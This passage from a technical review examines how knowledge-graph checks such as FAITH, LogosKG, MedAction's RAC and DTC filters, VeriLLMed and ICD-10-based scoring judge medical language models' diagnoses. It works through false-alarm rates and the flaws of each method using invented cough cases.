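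The graph is BIOS, which its developers compiled automatically from medical articles. Alber and colleagues removed synonyms, which left 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples.

The fourth step fixes a fault that the researchers found early on. The embedding model tended to match "does not treat" to "may treat", so the screen rejected the true statement about aspirin because the graph has no link for aspirin treating that kind of stroke. Detecting the negation and reversing the verdict corrects this, but it also makes the screen accept any negative claim about a link that the graph lacks. If the graph has no link between a disease and a treatment that works, the screen accepts the claim that the treatment doesn't work. This kind of misinformation is realistic. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 write false articles for the experiment, they suggested denying that a procedure works for its usual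 purpose.

Alber and colleagues also ran into the propranolol problem, so they listed relations that can't both be true of the same pair, such as "may treat" and "contraindication", and had the program drop the weaker match. This only raised F1 on single triples from 0.804 to 0.805. They left this step out of the final version because a graph with many types of relation would need an impractically long list.

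On passages of model-written medical text, the screen caught 91.9% of the harmful ones (its recall), with an F1 of 85.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the precision was 80.3%, which matches the supplement to the paper. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the precision as 81.3%. That figure may be the screen's recall on single triples, which was also 81.3%.

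The screen did much worse with the UMLS as its graph. Alber and colleagues found that the UMLS contained only about 11% of the true relations in their test, and it has no path from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. Yet FAITH got good results with the UMLS, probably partly because it can give partial credit for a path of several links, while a look-up rejects any relation that isn't directly in the graph.

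### What the false alarms would mean in practice

A precision of 80.3% means that about four in five warnings were right in the test, where harmful answers were very common. Warnings would be right as often in use only if harmful answers were as common there. The published figures are enough to work out how common they were in the test.

If *h* of 1,000 passages are harmful, the screen catches 0.919*h* and misses 0.081*h*. Its precision is 80.3%, so it flags 0.919*h* / 0.803 = 1.144*h* passages in total, of which about 0.225*h* are false alarms. Together with the misses, that makes 0.306*h* errors. The accuracy reported in the supplement is 78.1%, or 219 errors in 1,000 passages, so *h* is about 715.

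About 71% of the test passages were therefore harmful. The figures for the other graph and the other embedding models imply almost the same share, so this is unlikely to be a rounding error. The screen flagged about 161 of the 285 harmless passages, a false-alarm rate of about 56%. With the UMLS, the screen flagged nearly every passage, and the false-alarm rate was about 92%.

Now suppose that 1% of a medical chatbot's answers are harmful, and that the screen catches and wrongly flags the same shares as in the test. For 10,000 answers, the result would be:

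| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 5,590 | about 4,310 | 9,900 |
| Total | about 5,680 | about 4,320 | 10,000 |

Only 92 of roughly 5,680 flagged answers would be harmful, a precision of 1.6%. A doctor reviewing them would read more than 60 answers to find each harmful one, and would soon stop taking the warnings seriously. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 56% to below 1%.

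The screen is more useful for clearing answers than for flagging them. About 0.2% of the answers it doesn't flag would be harmful, compared with 1% of all answers. A hospital could use it to decide which answers need the least attention, although it would clear fewer than half of all answers.

Better extraction would reduce false alarms. Alber and colleagues also report a "manual" version, presumably using triples extracted by people. Its figures imply that half the test set was harmful and that the false-alarm rate was about 22%. At that rate, precision would still be only about 4% if 1% of answers were harmful. When they took triples straight from the graph and shuffled some to make false ones, F1 reached 0.993. The look-up therefore works almost perfectly when every claim uses the graph's terms and every true claim is in the graph. The false alarms come from the text-processing steps and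 from gaps in the graph.

Adding a second source of evidence is one way to cover gaps in the knowledge graph. *MedRAGChecker* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) splits answers into single claims and combines two signals for each: whether the medical articles that the system retrieved for the question support the claim, and whether the claim is consistent with a knowledge graph. An article can then still support a true claim that the graph lacks.

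### Filtering a list of diagnoses by distance

FAITH and the screen by Alber and colleagues both check general medical claims. A diagnostic filter also has to judge whether a disease belongs on a particular patient's list. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a simple rule for this in *LogosKG*. A language model reads a patient's notes and lists diagnoses, and a program extracts the clinical terms from the same notes. The program then finds every node in the knowledge graph within a set number of hops of those terms, and deletes any diagnosis it hasn't reached. In an optional second round, the model can add diseases the search found.

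LogosKG is mainly a faster way to run such searches. Its fastest version completed a five-hop search in about a tenth of a second on a graph of 407,000 UMLS nodes. That speed let Cheng and colleagues test search limits from one to five hops, while most earlier work had stopped at two or three.

One of their cases shows the effect of a one-hop limit. From a patient's progress note, the model listed asthma, kidney stones, high blood sugar, lactic acidosis and hypovolaemia (too little fluid in the bloodstream). The filter removed kidney stones and hypovolaemia. The correct answer was newly diagnosed diabetes with ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids. Ketoacidosis often causes hypovolaemia, so the filter had removed a sensible item. In the second round, the search returned eleven more diseases, and the model chose diabetes, which it had missed the first time.

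Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and two small open models on ProbSum, a set of hospital notes, and DDXPlus, a large set of symptoms paired with diagnoses. In every test, filtering raised precision and lowered recall compared with the unfiltered list. With a higher hop limit, the filter kept more of the correct diagnoses.

The best hop limit depended on the graph. In the UMLS, most correct diagnoses were within one or two hops of the patient's findings, but in PrimeKG some were four or five hops away. A limit high enough to include those would filter out very little. For an average ProbSum patient, a search of PrimeKG found 215 candidate diagnoses within two hops and 42,533 within five. The second figure is more than twice the number of diseases in PrimeKG, so it must include repeats or other kinds of node.

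Cheng and colleagues therefore tried filtering the candidates by name. The program kept a candidate only if its name closely resembled a term in the patient's notes. The experiment used GPT-5-mini on ProbSum. The table gives the results for the strictest setting, in per cent.

| Graph and filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS, no filter | 17.2 | 46.9 | 23.6 |
| UMLS, one hop | 37.9 | 27.2 | 28.7 |
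| UMLS, five hops | 38.2 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| PrimeKG, no filter | 13.3 | 47.5 | 19.4 |
| PrimeKG, one hop | 28.0 | 11.6 | 14.1 |
| PrimeKG, five hops | 26.9 | 12.0 | 14.2 |

With the UMLS, precision more than doubled, but the filter also removed about two in five of the correct diagnoses. With PrimeKG it removed about three in four, and F1 was lower than with no filter in every setting the researchers tried. The hop limit made almost no difference, probably because the name comparison largely determined which diagnoses passed. The filter passes diseases that the notes already mention much more easily than those a doctor would have to infer from the findings. That is a serious flaw, since the purpose of diagnosis is to infer the disease.

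Using distance alone also brings back the problem with labels. If a patient's notes mention propranolol, its "contraindication" link to asthma is enough to keep asthma on the list. A link from any single common symptom is also enough.

The filtered lists were more concise, but not always more useful. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade them from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For GPT-4.1 on the hospital notes, with the UMLS and a limit of five hops, succinctness rose from 4.59 to 5.00, but thoroughness fell from 3.00 to 1.25 and usefulness from 4.01 to 2.18. On DDXPlus, the accuracy grade rose from 3.66 to 4.24, but usefulness fell from 3.54 to 2.67.

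The filter had little or no benefit for models already trained on the diagnostic task, since it lowered their recall and raised their precision only slightly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models had learned connections between findings and diseases from real patients, some of which are missing from a general medical graph. The filter then deleted correct diagnoses because it could not find a path to them.

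## Rejecting turns where the diagnosis changes without evidence

The filter in LogosKG compares each diagnosis with the patient's findings. When a model works in turns, a program can also check how the differential changes from one turn to the next. If the model adds or removes a disease, the tests from the previous turn should be relevant to that disease. In the lucky path for the woman with the cough, the model replaces heart failure with bronchiectasis after a normal thyroid test, which is no reason for the change.

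*Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 468 cases with a simulated patient, in a setup based on the practical exams that medical students take. Having to seek evidence over several turns reduced the models' diagnostic accuracy by 12.75% and lowered the quality of their supporting evidence.

### How the check works

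Hsu and colleagues call their check Reasoning–Action Consistency (RAC). In MedAction it runs second, after a measure called Disease Trajectory Consistency (DTC) has cut off late turns that strayed from the correct diagnosis. For each remaining turn after the first, the program does the following:

1. It compares the differential with the one from the previous turn and lists every diagnosis that the model added or dropped.
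2. For each of these diagnoses, it finds the nearest test among those the model ordered in the previous turn, counting hops in ClinGraph.
3. It averages the distances.
4. If the average is above 3, it removes the previous turn, in which the model ordered the tests.

As a formula:

$$RAC_t=\frac{\sum_{d\in X_t} m(d)}{|X_t|},\qquad m(d)=\min_{q\in T_{t-1}} h(d,q)$$

- $X_t$ is the set of diagnoses that are on only one of the two lists, the one from turn $t$ or the one from the turn before.
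- $|X_t|$ is the number of diagnoses in that set, and $d$ is one of them.
- $T_{t-1}$ is the set of tests from the previous turn, and $q$ is one of them.
- $h(d,q)$ is the number of hops between the diagnosis and the test, and $m(d)$ is the number of hops to the nearest test.

Despite the name, a low RAC is good and a high one is bad.

Here are two invented cases. The first is the lucky path. In the second, the model starts with asthma and chronic bronchitis.

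| | Lucky path | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in turn 1 | thyroid test | breathing test, chest X-ray |
| Changes in turn 2, with hops to the nearest test | heart failure dropped (3), bronchiectasis added (5) | asthma dropped (1), bronchiectasis added (1), overactive thyroid added (5) |
| RAC | (3 + 5) / 2 = 4 | (1 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2.33 |
| Result with a threshold of 3 | fails | passes |

The second case passes even though neither test gives reason to suspect the thyroid, because the two well-supported changes lower the average distance. Nine good claims can hide a dangerous one in FAITH's average in the same way. Using the largest distance instead would reject this case, but it would reject more turns overall, since the largest distance is never smaller than the average.

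The formula also favours long lists of tests. Since only the nearest test counts, ordering another can lower RAC but never raise it. MedAction also counts tests from a section where the model can request routine blood work. A model that orders a dozen routine tests is therefore more likely to pass than one that orders a single well-chosen scan. Yet poorly targeted testing is one of the faults MedAction is meant to correct.

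### Why the threshold is three hops

Hsu and colleagues based the threshold on Baichuan-M3, one of the two models that generated their training paths. Baichuan-M3's correct samples had an average RAC of 3.3. A threshold of 3 is slightly stricter than this average, so it also removes turns, probably many, from paths that reached the right diagnosis.

A looser threshold of 4 kept 78% of the data instead of 53%, but final performance on MedR-Bench, a benchmark for multi-turn diagnosis, was 3.5% lower. If the 53% refers to the finished dataset of 32,681 training examples, the looser threshold would have added about 15,400 more.

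This comparison is the closest the paper comes to testing RAC alone, since the main comparisons apply DTC and RAC together. It is weak evidence for a threshold of 3, because the paper gives results for only two thresholds and compares them on a benchmark also used for the main results. The difference may also not be much larger than chance, since a later model's accuracy on MedR-Bench had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points across three runs.

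A comparison with the average RAC of bad turns, or of randomly paired tests and diseases, would be more useful, but Hsu and colleagues give neither figure. If random pairs in ClinGraph are also three or four hops apart, a threshold of 3 can't separate sound changes from unsound ones very well. This is plausible because hubs create shortcuts in medical graphs.

Doctors also did not review the turns that RAC removed. Models trained on the filtered data passed the RAC check more often than models trained on other data, but this is expected because the same check was used to select their training examples.

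### Test names without results

RAC uses the names of the tests but ignores their results. Suppose the model orders a CT scan and the airways look normal. Bronchiectasis is then much less likely, so dropping it from the list is sensible and adding it is a mistake. RAC gives both changes the same score because the distance between "CT scan" and "bronchiectasis" doesn't depend on what the scan shows, and the formula treats adding and dropping a diagnosis alike.

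A test can count as support for a change of diagnosis even when nobody performed it. MedAction's simulated hospital has results only for tests that appear in the original case report. For any other test, it returns a message that the test is unavailable because of equipment maintenance or a lack of specialised staff. The prompt then instructs the model to treat this as a reason to change direction and consider diagnoses that other tests could confirm. A model might therefore drop bronchiectasis because there was no CT scan, and the change would score as well as if the scan had been normal.

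In the failed path for the woman with the cough, the model changes its diagnosis to heart failure after learning that the CT scan is unavailable. A chest CT is probably close to heart failure in the graph, so this change could easily pass the RAC check, leaving only the comparison with the correct diagnosis to catch it.

RAC can also reject a justified change in diagnosis. The model has a running record of all earlier results, so in turn 3 it may correct its misreading of the X-ray from turn 1 and add bronchiectasis. But the program compares the new diagnosis only with the tests from turn 2. If those were thyroid and kidney tests, it rejects the correction.

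A better check would start from the test's result, such as "thick airway walls", instead of the test's name. This requires findings that a program can look up. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset of multi-turn diagnostic dialogues with the clinical evidence coded as UMLS concepts, and proposes knowledge-based measures for them. With coded findings, a program could measure the distance from the result to the diagnosis. It would still have to work out whether the result is evidence for or against the diagnosis.

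### Changes that RAC does not measure

If the model neither adds nor drops a diagnosis, $|X_t|$ is zero and the formula is undefined. A program needs separate rules for this case, for a turn that follows one with no tests, and for a diagnosis with no path to any test, but the paper doesn't give them. Hsu and colleagues have released their code, and anyone reusing the filter should check how the code handles these cases.

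No such rule can make RAC detect a model that ignores its evidence, because RAC can't tell whether new results are uninformative, in which case the list of diagnoses should stay the same, or contradict the leading diagnosis, in which case it should change. RAC therefore can't catch one of MedGemma's common errors, sticking to a first diagnosis despite contrary evidence.

RAC also doesn't depend on the order of the list. In the good path for the woman with the cough, bronchiectasis moves from third place to first after the X-ray, and asthma drops off. Only the loss of asthma affects RAC. If a model moved heart failure from the bottom of the list to the top for no reason, RAC would not change.

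### The filter removes the earlier turn

When a turn fails, MedAction removes the turn before it. MedAction gives two explanations for a high RAC, and they place the fault in different turns. One is that high values are a sign of arbitrary changes in the diagnosis, which would be a fault in the later turn. The other is that the removed turn "ordered ineffective tests", which would be a fault in the earlier turn.

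In the lucky path, both turns are bad, but the filter removes only turn 1, which has the pointless thyroid test. It keeps turn 2, where the model jumps to bronchiectasis. In Hsu and colleagues' later experiments, each turn is a separate training example, with everything before it as the input. If the normal thyroid result stays in that input, a model trained on turn 2 can still learn to make the jump.

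RAC does more harm when the model ordered good tests. Suppose the model orders a CT scan in turn 1, the scan shows widened airways, and in turn 2 the model adds two unrelated hormone disorders. RAC would discard turn 1, although ordering the scan was sensible, and would keep the unjustified change in turn 2 unless turn 3 also failed. RAC can never remove the last turn of a path, where the model commits to a diagnosis, because no turn comes after it.

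The program also makes only one pass. If it removes turn 2, turns 1 and 3 become adjacent, but the program doesn't check whether the tests in turn 1 support the differential in turn 3. Removing the later turn, or both turns, would fit the aim of the check better, but the paper doesn't compare these options.

### Checking against a reference path

Another approach is to work out possible lines of reasoning in advance and compare the trace with them. *VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for developers who want to find out why a medical model makes mistakes. The tool shows errors for a person to inspect and doesn't delete anything.

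The VeriLLMed paper tests its method on 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a set of licensing exam questions, with GPT-5-mini as the model. The model gives an answer and a reasoning path, written as medical concepts joined by arrows. A program matches the concepts to nodes in iBKH, a graph that combines 18 biomedical sources. The full graph has about 2.4 million nodes, but VeriLLMed mainly uses its 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms.

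The program then searches for the shortest paths from each finding in the question to the correct diagnosis. A language model discards paths irrelevant to the case, and the rest form the reference.

Xiang and colleagues adapted this method from *MedReason* (2025), which uses graph paths to produce training data. In *MedReason*, a language model receives the question, the answer and the paths, and writes an explanation based on the relevant paths. As a quality check, the model then has to answer the question using only that explanation. VeriLLMed uses the paths themselves as a standard of comparison.

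It sorts errors into three classes. In the table, $Reach(A,B)$ is 1 if the graph has a path from A to B and 0 otherwise. The correct diagnosis is $y^*$ and the model's answer is $\hat y$. In the invented examples, the correct diagnosis is bronchiectasis, the model answers heart failure, and the graph is very sparse.

| Error | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The model goes from A to B, but $Reach(A,B)=0$ | rash → bronchiectasis |
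| Branch | The model goes from A to B, $Reach(A,y^*)=1$ and $Reach(B,y^*)=0$ | breathlessness → heart failure |
| Missing | The model leaves out a reference concept M, $Reach(M,y^*)=1$ and $Reach(M,\hat y)=0$ | repeated chest infections, which the model never mentions |

These examples work only if the graph is sparse, because the definition allows paths of any length and lets them follow links between symptoms and diseases in either direction. In a fuller graph, a path could run from rash to measles to cough to bronchiectasis. $Reach$ would then be 1, and the claim that a rash suggests bronchiectasis would not count as an error. A path could also run from heart failure through breathlessness to bronchiectasis.

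By this definition, relation errors are most likely where the graph has few links for one of the concepts. In those cases, an error may reflect a gap in the graph rather than a mistake by the model.

### Valid routes that are not in the reference

Doctors can often reach a diagnosis in more than one good way. A doctor might suspect bronchiectasis from the repeated infections or from the X-ray, but the reference may contain only one of these routes. Whether VeriLLMed treats the other route as an error depends on the class.

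The program checks for relation and branch errors against the whole graph, not just the reference. It therefore doesn't flag a valid route that is missing from the reference as long as the graph contains it, but it can flag sound reasoning when the graph lacks the route. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete or outdated links can affect both classes of error.

Counting branch errors can also penalize good diagnostic reasoning, which includes considering diseases that turn out to be wrong. A model may step from breathlessness to heart failure to rule it out. If the graph has no path from heart failure to bronchiectasis, the correct diagnosis, that step counts as a branch error even when the model eventually reaches it.

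Only missing errors depend directly on the reference. A skipped reference concept counts as a missing error only if it leads to the correct diagnosis and not to the model's answer. If the model's answer is correct, the answer and the correct diagnosis are the same node, so no concept can meet both conditions. A correct answer therefore never has a missing error, even if the model took another valid route and skipped some of the reference concepts.

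That avoids penalizing valid detours, but it also lets lucky guesses pass. A model that ignores the cough, the infections and the X-ray and still answers bronchiectasis isn't marked for missing evidence. Even when the answer is wrong, the program won't report overlooked evidence if it lies on a valid route that the reference doesn't include, which Xiang and colleagues list as a limitation.

The risk is greater when a reference path affects training. *MedCEG* (2025) builds a graph of critical evidence for each case and rewards a model for covering the graph's nodes, getting the structure right and completing the chain of reasoning. If the graph contains only one of two valid routes, the reward could teach the model to avoid the other.

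Finding branch and missing errors also requires knowing the correct diagnosis, so a program can't look for them in a new patient's case. It can still check relation errors and RAC, which needs only the tests and the two lists of diagnoses.

### How well VeriLLMed works

Xiang and colleagues describe two sessions with developers who had also helped design the tool. They say these were not controlled studies. GPT-5-mini initially answered 81.5% of the 530 questions correctly, or about 432.

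One developer looked at the model's errors and noticed that many involved fever. The model tended to choose an infection when the correct answer was an immune or inflammatory disease. He added a few worked examples to the prompt, taken from questions outside the set, in which such symptoms had a non-infectious cause. The model then correctly answered all eight questions it had failed in this way, and accuracy rose to 84.3%.

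The other developer found that the model made relation errors with itching, often linking it to skin diseases when the reference linked it to autoimmune diseases or chronic diseases of other organs. Worked examples of such cases raised accuracy to 85.5%.

These gains amount to about 15 and 21 more correct answers. In the fever case, only eight came from the questions the developer had singled out, so about half of the improvement came from other questions. Worked examples can help a model whatever their subject, and neither session compared these examples with randomly chosen ones. The gains therefore don't show that the error classes identified the right problem.

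Six other people, all AI researchers or students, tried the tool in sessions of about an hour. All of them found it better for debugging than their usual methods, mostly reading failed cases one by one. Some found the display crowded or the medical terms hard to understand. Three wanted the graph to cover more, and one of them suggested adding anatomy and surgical procedures.

The study doesn't measure how often a flagged step was a real medical error. Measuring this would require doctors to review a sample of flagged and unflagged steps, as the clinicians did with individual claims in the test of FAITH.

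## Keeping the sound part of a failed diagnostic path

RAC is the second of MedAction's two checks. The first determines what happens to a path that ends in the wrong diagnosis. Filtering by outcome alone would discard the entire path.

Failed paths are common. Baichuan-M3, which generated some of MedAction's training paths, reached the correct diagnosis in 69% of cases on MedR-Bench and in 66% of 300 rare-disease cases that Hsu and colleagues compiled. If it did about as well on the training cases, outcome-only filtering would discard roughly a third of its paths. The rare-disease cases took 6.8 turns on average, so discarding a path that goes wrong in turn 6 also discards the five turns before it.

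Those early turns can show how to choose tests from little more than a complaint and a physical examination, and how to revise the differential when results come back. Successful paths show this too, but they come disproportionately from easier cases. MedAction starts with three attempts at each case. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, all three fail 34% of the time, and filtering by outcome alone then discards all three.

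MedAction instead tries to keep the opening turns of a failed path and cut the rest. When each turn is a separate training example, a path cut to its first three turns still provides three examples, even though it never reaches a diagnosis.

### The distance and the cutting rule

To decide where to cut, the program uses Disease Trajectory Consistency (DTC), the number of hops in PrimeKG between the model's leading diagnosis and the correct one:

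$$DTC_t=h(b_t,s^*)$$

- $b_t$ is the diagnosis at the top of the model's list in turn $t$.
- $s^*$ is the correct diagnosis, which comes from the case report.
- $h$ is the number of hops on the shortest path between them.

A DTC of 0 means the leading diagnosis is correct. The rest of the list doesn't affect the DTC, so a list with the correct disease in second place can have the same DTC as a list without it.

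The cutting rule has four steps:

1. Note the DTC of turn 1.
2. Start at the last turn and go back, no further than turn 2, until a turn has a DTC no greater than that of turn 1.
3. Keep that turn and everything before it, and cut everything after it.
4. If no turn passes, discard the whole path.

As a formula, the last turn to keep is

$$t^*=\max\{t : 2\le t\le T,\ DTC_t\le DTC_1\}$$

where $T$ is the last turn of the path.

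Unlike RAC, this rule needs no threshold, because it compares each path with its own first guess. In the failed path for the woman with the cough, the leading diagnosis goes from asthma to bronchiectasis to heart failure. If asthma is two hops from bronchiectasis and heart failure is four, the distances to bronchiectasis are 2, 0 and 4. The program keeps the first two turns and cuts the third.

A path that ends on the correct diagnosis has a final DTC of 0, provided the program matches both names to the same node. Since 0 is never greater than the first distance, the rule keeps the whole path, even if the distances were 3, 8, 7, 0. DTC therefore treats successful paths exactly as outcome-only filtering does, so a path that reached the diagnosis by luck passes unless RAC rejects it.

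### Four paths

The distances in this table are hypothetical.

| DTC at each turn | Latest turn that passes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 5, 6 | turn 3 | keep turns 1 to 3, cut turns 4 and 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 3 | none | discard the path |
| 4, 5, 6, 4, 7 | turn 4 | keep turns 1 to 4, cut turn 5 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | turn 4 | keep the whole path |

The rule is meant for paths like 4, 3, 2, 5, 6, where the model gets closer for three turns and then moves away. Even here, the program has to guess what went wrong when it chooses where to cut. In turn 3 the model orders tests, and in turn 4 it reads the results and moves from two hops away to five. The program keeps the test order and cuts the interpretation. That is right if the tests were sensible and the model misread the results, but wrong if the tests were poorly chosen, and the distances are the same in both cases.

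The program discards the whole path 2, 3, 4, 3, including its first turn, because every later turn is further from the correct diagnosis than the first. It keeps the path 4, 4, 4, 4, even though the discarded path is closer to the correct diagnosis in three turns and equally close in the other. A good first guess sets a higher standard for the rest of the path, so the rule can discard a path that was nearly right throughout and keep one that was never close.

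In the sequence 4, 5, 6, 4, 7, the program keeps turns 2 and 3, in which the model moved away from the correct diagnosis, because the rule does not check the turns between the first and the last one it keeps. These turns might be good medicine, such as considering a dangerous disease and ruling it out, or they might be aimless. RAC may remove some of them, but only if the changes in the differential are far from the tests in the graph.

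The path 4, 4, 4, 4 passes even though the model never got closer. The model may have kept one wrong diagnosis for all four turns, a fault MedAction is supposed to correct, or switched between four diseases that are each four hops away. If the differential never changed, RAC has nothing to measure either.

The rule for keeping a prefix requires only that it end no further from the correct diagnosis than the model's first guess. Hsu and colleagues call the prefixes they keep convergent, but this condition is much weaker than convergence. In both of the last two examples, the kept part ends exactly as far from the correct diagnosis as it began.

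Ties like these are probably frequent because hop counts are small whole numbers. In the later reinforcement learning experiments, the distance stayed the same after at least half of the tests the models ordered.

A stricter rule would keep a turn only if its DTC were lower than that of turn 1. It would still keep the first three turns of the path 4, 3, 2, 5, 6 but discard the last two examples. It would also discard a path that was correct from the start, because no distance is below 0, so it would need an exception for correct diagnoses. Hsu and colleagues accept ties in their later DTC-based reward partly because a model rewarded only for getting closer may keep switching diagnoses. That concern is weaker for a filter, because it sorts paths the model has already written.

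The published rule can also keep a final turn in which the model commits to a wrong diagnosis and stops ordering tests. This happens when the diagnosis is no further from the correct one than the first guess was, as in paths with DTCs of 4, 4, 4, 4 or 5, 4, 3. A model trained on that turn learns to close a case with the wrong answer. Outcome-only filtering would have removed the example. Cutting any final turn with a DTC above 0 would solve this and keep the earlier turns.

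### Judging early turns by the final diagnosis

Because DTC requires knowing the correct diagnosis, developers can use it to select training data or grade a model on published cases, but it can't guide the care of a new patient. Using the model's own final diagnosis instead wouldn't help, because the last distance would always be 0 and every path would pass.

Even in training, the correct diagnosis can be an unfair standard for early turns. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scoring guide for language models' medical answers, recommends judging a differential by the information available at that point, and not taking marks off a defensible one just because the diagnosis doctors later confirm wasn't at the top.

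DTC does the opposite. Suppose the woman with the cough also had swollen ankles and an enlarged heart on her X-ray. Ranking heart failure first would be sensible, even if a later CT scan showed that bronchiectasis explained her cough. DTC would still count this as a step in the wrong direction. A model that named bronchiectasis in turn 1 for no good reason would get a perfect score of 0.

The cases make this worse because they come from published case reports, which tend to be about unusual patients. The correct answer is therefore often a disease that a sensible doctor would not suspect first. A filter that favours early guesses close to that answer could teach a model to suspect rare diseases too soon. The cutting rule limits this effect because it compares each turn with the first guess and doesn't require any particular distance from the answer, but a lucky first guess can still cause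 the rule to cut a reasonable path.

Looking only at the top of the list also ignores part of a doctor's job. *ClinDEF* (2025), which tests models in simulated consultations, gives full marks for a differential only if it has at least three reasonable diagnoses, includes "highly lethal but treatable" conditions and lists evidence for and against each diagnosis. A model that adds a blood clot in the lungs to its list as a precaution gains nothing under DTC. If it ranks the clot first until a test rules it out, its DTC may rise.

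### Close in the graph, different at the bedside

DTC also assumes that diseases a few hops apart are similar in ways that matter to a patient. Hsu and colleagues had a clinician grade the paths of their trained model, but they don't report comparing graph distances with doctors' judgments.

The assumption can fail for strokes, which can come from a clot or a bleed. Drugs that dissolve clots can save a patient whose stroke came from a clot but kill one whose stroke came from a bleed. A graph that joins both kinds to a general "stroke" node puts them two hops apart, so a model that confuses them looks nearly right.

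DTC also counts every link as one hop, whatever its label. Suppose a graph joins propranolol to high blood pressure by an "indication" link and to asthma by a "contraindication" link. The two diseases are then two hops apart because of a drug that helps in one and harms in the other. Shared symptoms, proteins and other highly connected nodes can bring diseases close together in the same way.

Two diagnoses can even be forms of the same disorder and still have different consequences. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rare-disease diagnosis, describes a case in which the correct answer was the recessive form of Robinow syndrome, an inherited disorder of bone growth, and the system answered with a dominant form. A genetic test panel would still find the disorder, but the family would get the wrong risk estimate for future children. The study grades wrong answers on three separate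 scales, which works better for cases like this than a single distance.

### Partial credit from a disease hierarchy

Some researchers measure closeness with ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, instead of a general graph. ICD-10 is a tree whose chapters divide into blocks of related conditions, the blocks into categories such as asthma, and many categories into subcategories. Because the tree contains only diseases and their groups, two diagnoses can't be close just because they share a drug or a symptom.

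*Dr. Assistant* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the tree to score the model's diagnosis on a scale from 1.0 to 0. The program bases the score on how far down the tree the code for the model's diagnosis agrees with the code for the correct one. The disease pairs below illustrate the scale.

| Score | What the codes share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | the whole code | bronchiectasis (J47) for bronchiectasis (J47) |
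| 0.8 | the first four characters, ignoring the dot | a heart attack (I21.0) for a more specific type (I21.02) |
| 0.6 | the first three characters | allergic asthma (J45.0) for non-allergic asthma (J45.1) |
| 0.4 | the block | asthma (J45) for bronchiectasis (J47) |
| 0.2 | the first letter | pneumonia (J18) for bronchiectasis (J47) |
| 0 | none of these | heart failure (I50) for bronchiectasis (J47) |

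The scale gives sensible results for the woman with the cough, since asthma is a better guess than heart failure. But the two kinds of stroke (I61 and I63) are in the same block, so confusing them also earns 0.4. Guessing tuberculosis of the lungs (A15) when the answer is bronchiectasis earns 0, although tuberculosis causes a long-lasting cough and can lead to bronchiectasis. This is because ICD-10 puts tuberculosis in the chapter on infections and most other lung diseases in the respiratory chapter.

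The first letter is also only a rough guide to the chapter. The infections chapter covers both A and B, so tuberculosis and HIV (B20) score 0 against each other. The letter D covers some tumours as well as anaemia.

Guo and colleagues use the scale to test models, not as a training reward. For each correct diagnosis, the program takes the highest score among the model's suggestions, then averages these scores for each patient. On 242 cases, the average after five rounds of questions was 0.507 for their own model, Dr. Assistant, and 0.465 for GPT-5. An average near 0.5 could mean either that the model named half of the diseases exactly and missed the others completely, or that it named diseases in the right block or category nearly every time.

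Chouayfati and colleagues propose a similar measure for MTDiag but don't assign a number to each level. In their example, a model diagnoses a tension headache (G44.2) in a patient who has giant cell arteritis (M31.6), an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. The codes are in different chapters, so this counts as a severe miss. Naming a heart attack without its exact type counts only as a lack of detail. A wrong answer that matches another of the patient's recorded diseases counts as consistent with the case. Chouayfati and colleagues haven't yet used these measures to compare models.

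They also propose a separate index of harm with three tiers: recommending a treatment that is dangerous for the patient's real disease, delaying urgent care, and leaving out critical advice. The miss in the arteritis example is both distant and harmful. Confusing the two kinds of stroke is a near miss, but it could lead to the first tier of harm, so distance can't replace the index. ClinDEF also scores by danger, giving 0 to 4 points to a wrong diagnosis that could threaten the patient's life, such as muscle strain when the patient has a torn aorta.

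### What hierarchical scoring found

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *H-DDx*, tested 22 language models with another score based on ICD-10. It compares the model's whole list of diagnoses with a reference list, after the program has added the groups above each disease. For one patient, precision and recall are

$$P=\frac{|C\cap\hat C|}{|\hat C|},\qquad R=\frac{|C\cap\hat C|}{|C|}$$

where $C$ is the expanded reference list and $\hat C$ is the model's expanded list. Lim and colleagues average each measure over all patients and combine the averages into an F1 score called HDF1.

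If the only correct diagnosis is bronchiectasis, the expanded reference contains the disease, its block and its chapter. A model that answers only "asthma" matches the block and the chapter, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. Answering "pneumonia" scores 0.33, and answering "heart failure" scores 0.

Each model listed five diagnoses for each of 730 synthetic patients from DDXPlus. Lim and colleagues scored each level of the tree separately and found scores of about 60% for chapters, 40% for blocks, 30% for categories and 10% to 20% for subcategories. They conclude that models often recognise the broad medical area when they miss the exact disease.

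That is plausible, but the chapter level is also easy to match by chance. Lim and colleagues count 532 of the 730 patients under the respiratory chapter, so a model that put a lung disease on every list would match the chapter for nearly three quarters of the patients, whatever their symptoms.

The new score, HDF1, ranked the models differently from top-5 accuracy, which measures how often the correct disease is among a model's five suggestions. MediPhi, a small model with medical training, rose from 20th to second, while MedGemma, which also has medical training, rose only one place. Lim and colleagues see MediPhi's rise as evidence of a strength that top-5 accuracy does not capture. But all 22 HDF1 scores were between 0.289 and 0.367, so small differences could move a model many places. MediPhi also left the correct disease off its list for a third of the patients.

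In one case, the patient was a 48-year-old woman with bronchiectasis. MediPhi scored 0.57 without listing bronchiectasis, while GPT-4o listed it and scored 0.21. Lim and colleagues consider this fair because MediPhi's list was more coherent, and they point out that pneumonia and bronchitis are in the same chapter as bronchiectasis.

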